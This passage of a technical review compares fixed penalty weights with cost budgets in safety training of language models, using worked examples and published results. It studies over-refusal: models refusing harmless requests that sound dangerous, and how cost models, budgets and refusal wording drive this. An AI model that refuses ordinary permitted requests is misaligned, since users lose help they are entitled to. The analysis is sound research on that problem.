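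| Number | As a fixed weight: probability | Accuracy | As a step size: probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

The moving multiplier came within one percentage point of the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes, and no fixed weight came that close. It missed at the five smallest step sizes, which included a step size of zero, where the multiplier never moves.

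The score of 15 to 0 exaggerates the difference, though. In the successful runs the multiplier ended at about 1.83, but the grid of weights jumped from 1 to 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid may well contain a weight that works. If a fixed weight of 1.83 gives 70%, interpolation suggests that a weight must be between about 1.77 and 1.89 to come within a percentage point of the target. A grid on which each value is 2.15 times the last would include a weight in that range only about one time in twelve.

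The experiment therefore shows that the right fixed weight is hard to guess, but it doesn't show that the best fixed weight gives a worse model. The difficulty of guessing is still a disadvantage, because longer training can make up for a small step size but not for a poor weight. But this classifier has three parameters and is trained on all its data at every step. Language-model training estimates costs from small, noisy batches, so the choice of step size probably matters more there.

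The seven runs of the image-classifier search described earlier, with its limit of 50% active connections, show what the guessing costs:

| Run | Weight | Active connections | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

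Run 2 had already met the limit, and run 7 slightly exceeded it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that overshooting the limit hurts performance, but their table hardly supports this. The smallest network was only 0.02 points less accurate than the last one, though accuracy on new images might differ more. Based on these figures, a developer who only needed to stay below 50% could have stopped after two runs.

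Adjusting the multiplier during training adds little time to each run. The median training time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) for the linear classifier and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) for the image classifier. Seven fixed-weight runs of the image classifier take about 57 minutes, compared with just over eight minutes for one run that adjusts the multiplier.

The extra overhead can be larger in reinforcement learning. Safe RLHF estimates separate advantages for the reward and the cost, which normally takes two critics, while a fixed weighted sum needs only one. When training a language model, a second critic can take up a lot of memory.

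### A test in which neither was the favourite

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, propose a separate limit for every training example. They use a fixed penalty and a limit on the average only as baselines. Their study is valuable here because they had no stake in which baseline did better.

Their safety experiment starts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that follows instructions and never refuses. They train it without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The aim is to keep its answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence, while requiring that a stock refusal become probable on unsafe prompts and stay improbable on safe ones.

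The fixed penalty multiplies the refusal terms by 5 throughout. The limits on the average use moving multipliers, each of which applies to every prompt its limit covers. In the new method, each example i has its own multiplier λᵢ. If v is the amount by which the example breaks its limit, training adds the penalty

α · max(0, v + λᵢ/(2α))²

where α is a constant. The multiplier grows for as long as the example breaks its limit, so the stubborn examples get more and more weight. A positive multiplier also makes the penalty start before the example reaches its limit.

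The next table gives the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples and the divergence from the original model on ordinary requests. Lower is better for both.

| | Worst violations | Divergence on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 1.9 ± 0.8 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Limit on every example | 0.09 ± 0.002 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |

A limit on the average did no better than a fixed penalty in the worst cases, but a separate limit for each example cut violations in those cases by more than two thirds. The limit on the average seems to have disturbed the model's ordinary answers far less than the fixed penalty did, though the two models were not equally safe.

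The 0.38 figure apparently comes from a model trained with a loose limit, for which Hounie and colleagues elsewhere report a divergence of 0.37. On a separate set of prompts, a cost model from Safe RLHF rated 53 ± 10% of that model's responses harmless, compared with 71 ± 9% for the fixed penalty. A stricter limit raised the share to 78 ± 30% but also raised the divergence to 5 ± 1, well above the fixed penalty's 1.9. Neither method clearly won, because the fixed-penalty model was safer than the loose-limit model and closer to the original than the strict-limit one.

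The fixed penalty was also at a disadvantage because Hounie and colleagues tried only one weight in this task, but five limits on the average. They applied the same weight to safe and unsafe prompts, and found that it was too strong for the safe ones and too weak for the unsafe ones. Tuning a separate weight for each type of prompt might have worked much better. Budgets easily beat fixed weights in the driving test of Constrained GRPO, but that comparison was similarly limited, with only two sets of weights.

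The researchers evaluated the models using methods independent of the training. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and used GPT-5.1 to compare each model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions. A 50% win rate in this comparison means no loss of quality.

| | Refusals of unsafe prompts | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 50.0% |
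| Loose limit on the average | 39.7% | 49.6% |
| Medium limit on the average | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Strict limit on the average | 100.0% | 41.2% |
| Limit on every example | 99.8% | 45.0% |

When models refused nearly all unsafe prompts, limits on every example lowered the win rate by five points, and a limit on the average lowered it by about nine. These figures have no error bars, and the divergence reported with them for the strict limit is 0.17, which contradicts the 5 ± 1 above. Perhaps they describe one lucky run. Hounie and colleagues give no AlpacaEval result for the fixed penalty, so we can't tell from this table whether it does more or less damage than a budget.

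The researchers' most even comparison of weights and budgets concerns passage ranking rather than harm. A small model ranks ten passages by how well they answer a query. It should put short passages near the top, as long as the correct passage outscores the others by a required margin. The researchers tried five fixed weights on the margin and five limits on its average. The relevance score is 1 if the correct passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. A lower length score means shorter passages near the top.

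| Fixed weight | Relevance | Length score | Limit on the average | Relevance | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.394 | 150.6 | 50 | 0.505 | 152.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.487 | 157.6 | 60 | 0.543 | 157.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.571 | 164.4 | 75 | 0.591 | 160.2 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 182.2 | 90 | 0.638 | 168.4 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 198.4 | 100 | 0.637 | 185.4 |

For every weight except the smallest, at least one limit gave both better relevance and shorter passages. A coarse grid can't explain that, for the reason given earlier, so the cause must lie in the training or the network. This is the best evidence so far that a budget with a moving multiplier can produce a better model, not just reduce tuning. But it comes from one task and a model that ranks text instead of writing it.

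Separate limits for each passage did better still, with a relevance of 0.743 and a length score of 186.2. A model trained for relevance alone had a relevance of 0.740 and a length score of 202.9. In this task, replacing a limit on the average with a limit for each passage made a bigger difference than replacing a fixed weight with a limit on the average.

Hounie and colleagues also claim that neither larger fixed penalties nor tighter limits on the average reduce the largest violations. Their results contradict the claim about penalties. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut the average of the worst 5% of violations from 112 to 21. None of the five limits on the average brought that figure below 112.

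The ranking task also shows that the multiplier's step size can matter. Hounie and colleagues tested the version with a limit for every passage after removing the quadratic part of the penalty. Without it, relevance was 0.711 at a step size of 1 but only 0.488 at 0.001. With it, relevance stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

In a third task, models with about a billion parameters had to decide whether to call a software tool, ask a follow-up question or admit that they couldn't help. The researchers tried four weights and four combinations of limits on a Llama model, chose the best of each on held-out data, and reused those settings on a second model, xLAM-2. On the Llama model, accuracy was 74.4 ± 0.8% with the fixed penalty and 71.7 ± 5.4% with limits on the average. On xLAM-2, it was 78.9 ± 0.7% with the fixed penalty and 82.1 ± 0.6% with the limits. This gives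 some support to Ramirez and colleagues' claim that limits carry over to new models better than weights do, though the reused weight still worked reasonably well.

### Fixed coefficients that beat Safe RLHF

Two studies report that a coefficient that stays fixed during training can outperform Safe RLHF. Huang and colleagues calculated the multiplier from a required safety improvement, as described earlier, and then trained Alpaca-7B with DPO. They used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round and compared their models with the one Dai and colleagues released after that round. GPT-4 Turbo judged safety on Dai and colleagues' prompts and helpfulness on ordinary AlpacaEval requests, which avoids giving safe models undue credit for helpfulness. Huang and colleagues' models had the best tradeoff between safety and helpfulness of all the methods compared.

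Wachi and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B and tested SACPO, their two-stage method, with several fixed values of β/λ. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on the 83 provocative ones. Their best models did better on both than the released Safe RLHF models, even though the second- and third-round Safe RLHF models were trained on more data.

In both studies, the fixed coefficient had more chances to do well than Safe RLHF. Huang and colleagues trained models for eight safety targets and compared them with one released Safe RLHF model. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and compared the results with three released Safe RLHF models, and neither group retuned Safe RLHF for its tests.

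Both studies also replaced reinforcement learning with direct training on comparisons, and this change alone could explain the results. Wachi and colleagues got much worse results when they changed the training algorithm for the safety stage from DPO to KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad.

The two studies show that a developer can get a good model without changing the coefficient during training. They offer weaker evidence on whether to set a cost limit. Huang and colleagues set one and derived the coefficient from it, so their result supports a budget as much as a fixed coefficient. The experiments with primal-dual DPO are no more decisive, because the main version never updated λ.

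Wachi and colleagues chose not to update the multiplier because measurements of a language model's helpfulness and safety are noisy and repeated training takes a lot of computing. Instead, they suggest training one model for helpfulness, then training a copy of it further with a deliberately large safety coefficient. A developer can then search for a good tradeoff by averaging the two models' parameters in different proportions, with no further training. Theory doesn't guarantee that these mixtures will behave well, but in tests with proportions of 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1, they gave a useful range of tradeoffs and did better than mixtures of a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model.

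Parameter averaging weakens the argument that fixed weights take many training runs to tune. Ramirez and colleagues count a full training run for every weight a developer tries, but with averaging, two training stages are enough to produce any number of candidate models. The developer still has to measure how harmful each candidate is and decide how much harmfulness is acceptable.

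## Does a budget reduce over-refusal?

A cost budget reduces over-refusal if the developer would otherwise have picked too high a penalty weight. It can make over-refusal worse if the budget is very strict or the cost model assigns high costs to harmless answers. We found no experiment that compares budgets with fixed weights on a standard over-refusal test, so these conclusions are based on the mathematics and indirect evidence.

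Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but sounds like a question about killing a snake. When developers strengthen safety training so that a model refuses a larger share of dangerous requests, it often also refuses more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

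### The case for a budget

A fixed weight keeps rewarding lower costs after the model is safe enough, as Ray and colleagues warned, while a multiplier falls once the cost is below the budget. Dai and colleagues make this argument for Safe RLHF. They write that by the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness rather than increasing it.

However, the multiplier falls to zero only if the policy would meet the budget without any penalty. Otherwise it settles at the matching weight λ*. In the earlier three-answer example, λ* is 0.77 for a budget of −1. The refusal's cost is two points lower than the partial answer's, so the penalty still favors the refusal by 1.54 points, even though the partial answer was already safe. A budget therefore improves on a fixed weight only when the developer would have guessed a weight higher than λ*.

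The tests in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* support this part of the argument. Penalty weights above λ* also reduced helpfulness unnecessarily in a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But the prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset built around 14 categories of harm, so the lost helpfulness may have little to do with harmless requests.

An indicator cost removes more of the incentive because it is the same for the partial answer and the refusal. In the three-answer example, refusals then stay below 8.3% however large the fixed weight is. A developer can therefore stop rewarding unnecessary caution without setting a budget.

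### How strict is a budget of −3?

A strict budget can exclude safe answers as too harmful. In the three-answer example, the partial answer has a cost of −1, so a budget of −3 would exclude it and leave only refusals.

The budget of −3 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF didn't make the model useless. Human judges rated the final model's helpfulness 364 Elo points above that of Alpaca-7B, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. But Alpaca-7B was a weak baseline, and the test prompts came from the 14 harm categories, open-source datasets and red-teaming. A model could do well on such prompts and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

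How strict the budget of −3 was depends on the costs of ordinary replies. If the cost model gave most harmless answers a cost of −6, the policy could meet the budget easily. If it gave them −1, the budget would put pressure on the policy to refuse even harmless requests.

### One false alarm under each method

On a harmless request, the penalty encourages refusal only if the cost model gives the answer a higher cost than the refusal. If the costs are equal, they cancel out, whatever the coefficient.

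Suppose we add the Python question to the three-answer example, and users ask it as often as the dangerous question. The numbers are again invented. Answering has a reward of 2 and refusing −1. An accurate cost model gives both replies a cost of −3. The reference model refuses 5% of the time, and β is still 1. With a budget of −2 for the average cost over both questions, the multiplier is again 0.77.

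Now suppose the cost model reacts to the word "kill" and gives the helpful answer a cost of +1.

| | Coefficient | Refuses the Python question | Refuses the dangerous question | Answers the dangerous question unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate cost model, either method | 0.77 | 0.3% | 26% | 13% |
| False alarm, weight stays at 0.77 | 0.77 | 5% | 26% | 13% |
| False alarm, budget stays at −2 | 1.64 | 65% | 70% | 0.2% |

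The false alarm does far more damage under the budget. It raises the measured average cost, so training raises the multiplier, which increases the penalty from the same false alarm. Refusals of the dangerous question also rise, although nothing about that question has changed. A developer who retuned the fixed weight to bring the average back to −2 would get the same policy, but without retuning, the fixed weight stays the same despite the error.

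If the cost model also wrongly flags the refusal, giving both replies a cost of +1, a fixed weight has no effect on the Python question. The budget, however, becomes impossible to meet, because the replies to the dangerous question would have to average a cost of −5 and the safest one has a cost of −3. The multiplier would therefore grow without limit.

### How often does the cost model raise false alarms?

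In the CS-RLHF paper, Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled responses from Safe RLHF's own test data. It caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. They then trained their own cost model on the same training data, using only the safe and unsafe labels. It flagged 22 safe responses and missed eight unsafe ones.

Flagging 422 safe responses makes the overall accuracy 57.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the much higher accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported in every round. The two teams may have used different versions of the cost model, different test data or different cutoffs. Until someone explains the gap, the false-alarm rate of about 90% shouldn't be taken as typical of learned costs.

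Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern when the Safe RLHF policy answered 1,000 prompts from their own test set. The CS-RLHF cost model passed 714 replies that a human expert confirmed as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 86 replies that the expert considered safe, so it must have flagged at least 628 of the 714. The test set deliberately includes safe responses with alarming words, which the CS-RLHF cost model was trained to handle.

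The cost model seems to flag refusals too. One reply that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it scored 0.70, in the unsafe range. The count of false alarms therefore doesn't measure how strongly the cost model encourages refusals, which depends on the difference in cost between answering and refusing the same request.

A better cost model may not reduce refusals either. Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model in Safe RLHF's training method with their own and asked people to judge the results. Safe replies rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. The share that was safe but unhelpful roughly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.7%, though some of those replies were probably proper refusals of dangerous prompts. Pandit and colleagues also labelled any response with a possible malicious use as unsafe,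 whatever the user's purpose, so their cost model could easily penalize a good answer to a fireworks technician.

### Can ranking push a safe response above zero?

Pandit and colleagues back up their criticism of the ranking term with a worked example. A very safe response has a fixed cost C₁ of −0.9. A second response is also safe, but raters find it slightly more harmful, and training has to choose its cost, C₂. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that involves C₂ is

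−N · log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K · log σ(−C₂)

The first term falls as C₂ rises, and the second falls as C₂ drops. They balance when

σ(C₂) = (N/K) · σ(C₁ − C₂)

If N/K is about 2, the solution is C₂ = 0.1, which counts as unsafe. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons and five labels, a ratio of 2, so Pandit and colleagues conclude that five responses are enough to make a safe one count as unsafe.

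The calculation treats all ten comparisons as if they were between the same two responses, but only four involve the second response. It also has the label-counting problem noted earlier. With one label term for each ranking term, as in Safe RLHF's loss, N/K is 1, and the balance is at C₂ = C₁/2, or −0.45. The second response stays safe, as it would for any negative C₁.

The ranking term doesn't explain the false alarms in this example, but it does create a cost difference between two safe responses, so the penalty favours the safer one. If the safer response is a refusal and the other is a good answer, raters who rank them honestly train the cost model to give the refusal a lower cost, which encourages refusing. Training on labels alone doesn't push the model to assign the two responses different costs.

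The false alarms more likely come from how a neural network generalises. It scores all responses with the same parameters, so a word that is common in unsafe responses can raise the cost score of a safe response that contains it.

### How benchmarks measure over-refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks consist of requests that look dangerous but are safe to answer. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these benchmarks by measuring how often the same group of language models refused the prompts in each.

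| Benchmark | Prompts | Topics | Written by | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 18 | People | 12.1% |
| OKTest | 350 | 18 | People | 19.8% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 10 | Language models | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 44 | Language models | 40.5% |

XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts, which matter because a model can get a perfect score on the safe prompts by answering everything. OR-Bench is far larger, but Zhang and colleagues consider its prompts less varied because a language model wrote them in a single round, with little quality control.

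For FalseReject, one language model writes a prompt that should look dangerous but be harmless, and another judges whether it is harmless. Other models then try to answer it, and the prompt passes only if at least one of them refuses. A final model checks that the prompt is a fair test. If the prompt fails, the first model uses the feedback to try again. Human annotators checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set.

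The high refusal rate is partly due to this selection. FalseReject scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often people run into needless refusals in ordinary use.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Many search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses polite evasions and can misjudge a helpful answer that opens with an apology. Zhang and colleagues instead had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort responses into direct refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. They report two measures for harmless prompts:

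compliance rate = full answers / all responses

useful safety rate = (full answers + safe partial answers) / all responses

Counting partly useful responses can change a model's score considerably. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5% of the FalseReject test prompts, but its useful safety rate was 99.7%, so nearly all its other responses were at least partly useful. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the prompts. These were leading models in early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

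### The missing comparison

No adequate test of whether a budget reduces over-refusal has turned up. Such a test would have to meet the conditions for any fair comparison of weights and budgets. It would also have to compare how often models refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, using models that are equally safe on dangerous prompts. Without equal safety, the comparison would show little about the budget's effect, because a less cautious model nearly always refuses less.

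The closest evidence comes from Pandit and colleagues, who ran XSTest on a Safe RLHF model and their own CS-RLHF model. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF model properly answered 221 of the 250 safe prompts and properly refused 179 of the 200 harmful ones. The CS-RLHF model properly answered 225 and properly refused 191. The difference of four answers on the safe prompts is well within chance. Both methods set a budget, and they use different cost models, so the comparison can't show whether a budget reduces over-refusal more than a fixed penalty weight does.

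When the Safe RLHF cost model scored the same replies, it accepted only 18 of the answers to safe prompts, yet the policy trained with Safe RLHF still answered 88% of those prompts properly. The cost model also accepted only 14 of the refusals of harmful prompts, which fits the idea that it flags answers and refusals alike. Such false alarms would raise the multiplier without pushing the policy strongly towards refusing.

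In a July 2026 study that included both fixed penalties and average limits, Hounie and colleagues measured the probability of a stock refusal on safe prompts but did not report refusal rates for them. Their fixed penalty was too strong on safe prompts. It worked against over-refusal because their loss penalized the model for refusing safe requests, whereas an ordinary cost model penalizes only harm.

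### Refusal wording in the training data

Some over-refusal starts before a developer chooses a weight or a budget. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied the example responses that teach a model to turn down dangerous requests. These responses typically open with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 dangerous requests, changing only the form of the responses to the dangerous requests.

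The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests after each kind of training. Higher is better on XSTest-Safe and OKTest, which contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and lower is better on MaliciousInstruct, which contains harmful requests.

| Training responses to dangerous requests | XSTest-Safe | OKTest | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
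| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 5% |

Dropping the stock phrase raised compliance on XSTest-Safe from 39% to 71%, but it also raised compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6%. Compliance with AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, stayed at 2%. On four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, average compliance was 20% without the phrase and 21% with it. The results for Mistral-7B were similar, with compliance rising from 49% to 75% on XSTest-Safe and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct.

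Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening teaches the model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. To test this, they added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance on harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% when the chosen word was "drug", "kill" or "money". The result for "money" is less convincing, because compliance on harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% with each of the other four words.

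Compliance on XSTest-Safe was only 44% even when every response to a dangerous request began with a friendly "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reason for refusing. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised compliance to 55%, so repetition seems to be much of the problem, in addition to the wording itself.

Other work also suggests that the training data contributes to over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refuse harmless requests more often when the requests are close in meaning to cues the models learned to associate with refusing. Adding harmless training examples that resemble those cues reduced over-refusal more than adding general harmless text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes an extra stage, before safety training, that teaches the model to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. But *Revisiting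 Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers still understand little about why models trained on correct safety labels refuse harmless requests.

Kim and Kim used no reward model, cost model or multiplier. Their result matters for weights and budgets because a model trained on such examples often becomes the reference model for the next stage, and the best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities. In the Python example with an accurate cost model, a reference model that refuses 5% of the time leads to 0.3% refusals after training, and one that refuses half the time leads to 4.7%. Changing the weight or the budget would not lower that figure, because answering and refusing have the same cost. A higher reward for answering or a smaller KL penalty would.

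### One limit for each kind of error

An ordinary cost budget limits harm but sets no limit on needless refusals. Hounie and colleagues set both in their safety experiment. If π(refusal | x) is the probability that the policy gives a stock refusal to prompt x, the two limits are

π(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for unsafe prompts

π(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for safe prompts

The floor ε_U makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the ceiling ε_H keeps it from refusing harmless ones. When these limits apply to averages, training has a separate multiplier for each limit. If refusals of harmless requests become too probable, the ceiling's multiplier rises and pushes their probability back down. A single cost budget can't do this because it has no term that rises when the model refuses too much.

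Hounie and colleagues set the limits on the refusal's average log-probability per token, to avoid numerical problems with tiny probabilities. The ceiling was −2 per token, so the probability of a ten-token refusal must stay below e^(−20), or about two in a billion. One of the stricter floors was −0.24 per token, which gives the same sentence a probability of at least 9%. The model can also refuse in other words, so its overall refusal rate can be higher, and with this setting it refused all the unsafe test prompts.

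The two limits also have weaknesses. The developer must label each prompt as safe or unsafe, and the fireworks request is neither. The ceiling covers only one stock refusal sentence, so a model could satisfy it by refusing in different words. The safe training prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where needless refusals are probably rare. To control over-refusal on questions like the Python one, the safe set would have to include safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

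If the network can't tell harmless lookalikes from dangerous requests, it can't meet strict limits on both harm and over-refusal. Both multipliers would then keep rising and pull the policy in opposite directions. The developer would at least see this conflict in the training logs. With only a harm budget, the conflict wouldn't show up as long as the model refused enough requests to stay within the budget.

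A developer could get much of the benefit of a budget with fixed weights, by using one penalty for harmful answers and another for needless refusals. The main improvement comes from measuring over-refusal during training. A budget then lets the developer specify how much over-refusal is acceptable.

### How developers have combined the scores

Three recipes from large developers address the problem through the reward, without limiting average harm. Here h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, where a higher s means safer.

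| Recipe | Reward for a response, before any KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | s if the prompt is tagged as risky or s is below 0.15, otherwise h |
| Rule-based rewards (OpenAI, 2024) | r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … |
| Safe-completions (OpenAI, 2025) | h × s |

Dai and colleagues mention Llama 2 as an example of a method that needs hand-set weights, but Llama 2's rule works more like a switch between helpfulness and safety scores. On an ordinary prompt, a response that clears the safety threshold of 0.15 gets no extra reward for being safer, so a needless refusal gets a low helpfulness score. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so a refusal can beat a useful answer by being only slightly safer. Over-refusal would therefore depend heavily on which prompts Meta tagged, and a tag on the Python question would remove any reward for answering it well.

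OpenAI's rule-based rewards add or subtract points for specific features of a response. Each φ is a language model's judgment of one feature, such as whether the response refuses or lectures the user, and each w is a weight fitted to example comparisons and then held fixed. The rules depend on the kind of request, so a refusal loses points when the rules require an answer. OpenAI reported a combined score of 97.1 for avoiding both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. This fixed-weight method addresses over-refusal directly, but OpenAI didn't compare it with a budget.

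In safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues multiply the helpfulness score by the safety score, s. Once s reaches its maximum of 1, the policy can increase its reward only by being more helpful. A refusal with no helpfulness gets zero, the same as a helpful but clearly unsafe answer. If a partial answer to the fireworks request scored 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward would be 0.6, higher than either.

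This gives the saturation point that supporters of budgets want, and applies it to each response instead of the average. The safety score also drops less for a minor lapse than for a serious one.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training, both in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with o3. Safe-completion training made replies considerably more helpful, improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and made the remaining failures less severe. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence of the reward's own effect. Because their baseline was refusal training, they don't show whether a well-chosen budget would have done as well.

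## What does meeting the budget guarantee?

Meeting a cost budget guarantees only that one cost model's scores, averaged over one set of prompts, stay within the limit. It doesn't limit how many replies are harmful or how harmful the worst ones are. Researchers have proposed stricter conditions on single replies, on the whole range of costs, and on the probability of exceeding the budget by chance. All of these conditions depend on the cost model being right.

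### What an average allows

When Dai and colleagues gave up requiring every reply to cost at most zero and limited the average instead, they described the threshold as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. The connection is loose. Under a budget of −3, a policy can give replies with a cost of +3 a tenth of the time if its other replies cost about −3.67:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−3.67) ≈ −3

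The harmful share can be much larger if the cost model gives safe replies lower scores. If harmful replies cost h and safe ones cost −m, the policy meets the budget as long as the harmful share is at most

(m − 3) / (m + h)

When h = 3, up to 10% of the replies could be harmful if m = 3.67, and up to 54% if m = 10.

An indicator cost prevents safe replies from offsetting violations because a safe reply can't score below 0, but the violations can still fall on one group of users. If the budget allows a 2% violation rate and 2% of prompts are about self-harm, the policy could break the rule on every one of those prompts and still meet the budget.

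With a learned cost, very safe replies to easy prompts can offset harmful replies to hard ones. Suppose replies to easy prompts cost −5 and the budget is −3. If half the prompts are easy, replies to the hard ones can average at most −1. If 80% are easy, replies to the hard ones can average up to +5. Training encourages this offsetting because it applies the same multiplier to every prompt. The policy tends to stay harmful where harm earns the most reward, and to keep the average cost down by making other replies safer where that loses little reward.

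Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. To test for it, they picked training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further. In their experiments, about a third of the 128 replies in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

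### Penalising each unsafe reply

Peng and colleagues propose a method called RePO, which ignores any cost below zero. For a given coefficient λ, it maximises

E[r − λ · max(c, 0)] − β · KL

Replacing each reply's cost c with max(c, 0) makes a very safe reply count as zero instead of a large negative number, so it can't offset a harmful one. The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if every reply has a cost of zero or less. This turns the strict condition that Dai and colleagues gave up into a condition on an average, which reinforcement learning can handle. CS-RLHF also ignores costs below a limit, but it applies its rectified penalty after averaging, when safe replies have already offset harmful ones.

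RePO sorts each batch of replies into safe and unsafe ones. It trains the policy on reward alone for the safe replies and on (r − λc)/(1 + λ) for the unsafe ones. It then raises the coefficient λ by a step size times the batch average of max(c, 0). That average is never negative, so λ never falls, and Peng and colleagues cap it.

RePO can approach the strict condition but not reach it. No policy can make the average of max(c, 0) negative, so Slater's condition fails. With a KL penalty, every finite λ also leaves some probability on unsafe replies.

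The three-answer example shows why RePO needn't reduce helpfulness much. At a coefficient of 2, the plain penalty gave 83% refusals. RePO's objective gives 8% refusals, 91% partial answers and 1% unsafe answers, because it no longer rewards a refusal for being safer than a partial answer.

In the main experiment, both methods had a cost limit of zero. The table shows the change in average reward, the average cost, and the share of replies with a cost of zero or less. The last column shows the share of replies that GPT-4o rated safe on roughly 500 prompts, most of them from other datasets.

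| | Reward | Average cost | Within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest example of low-cost replies offsetting high-cost ones. Its average cost was almost seven points below the limit, but nearly a quarter of its replies exceeded the limit.

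It is less clear how much of RePO's advantage comes from ignoring negative costs. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that one change, but on Llama they also gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high and multiplied its reward term by 0.05. Either setting could have made the model safer. The scores in the middle columns come from the same cost model used in training, so GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence.

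The per-example limits that Hounie and colleagues tested in July 2026 have a similar aim, but each example gets its own multiplier.

### Limiting the whole range of costs

Another approach compares all of a policy's costs with those of the reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, call their version RAD. Write Q(q) for the cost that a share q of replies do not exceed, so that only the worst tenth of replies cost more than Q(0.9). The ideal condition is

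Q_policy(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1

This is first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new policy exceeds any given level of harm no more often than the reference model does.

Suppose half the reference model's replies have a cost of +2 and half have a cost of −2. A policy with 10% of its replies at +3 and the rest at −3.67 has an average cost three points lower, but it fails the dominance condition because the worst tenth of its replies are at +3, compared with +2 for the reference model.

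Dominance is hard to train for directly, so RAD uses a relaxed condition:

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_policy(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

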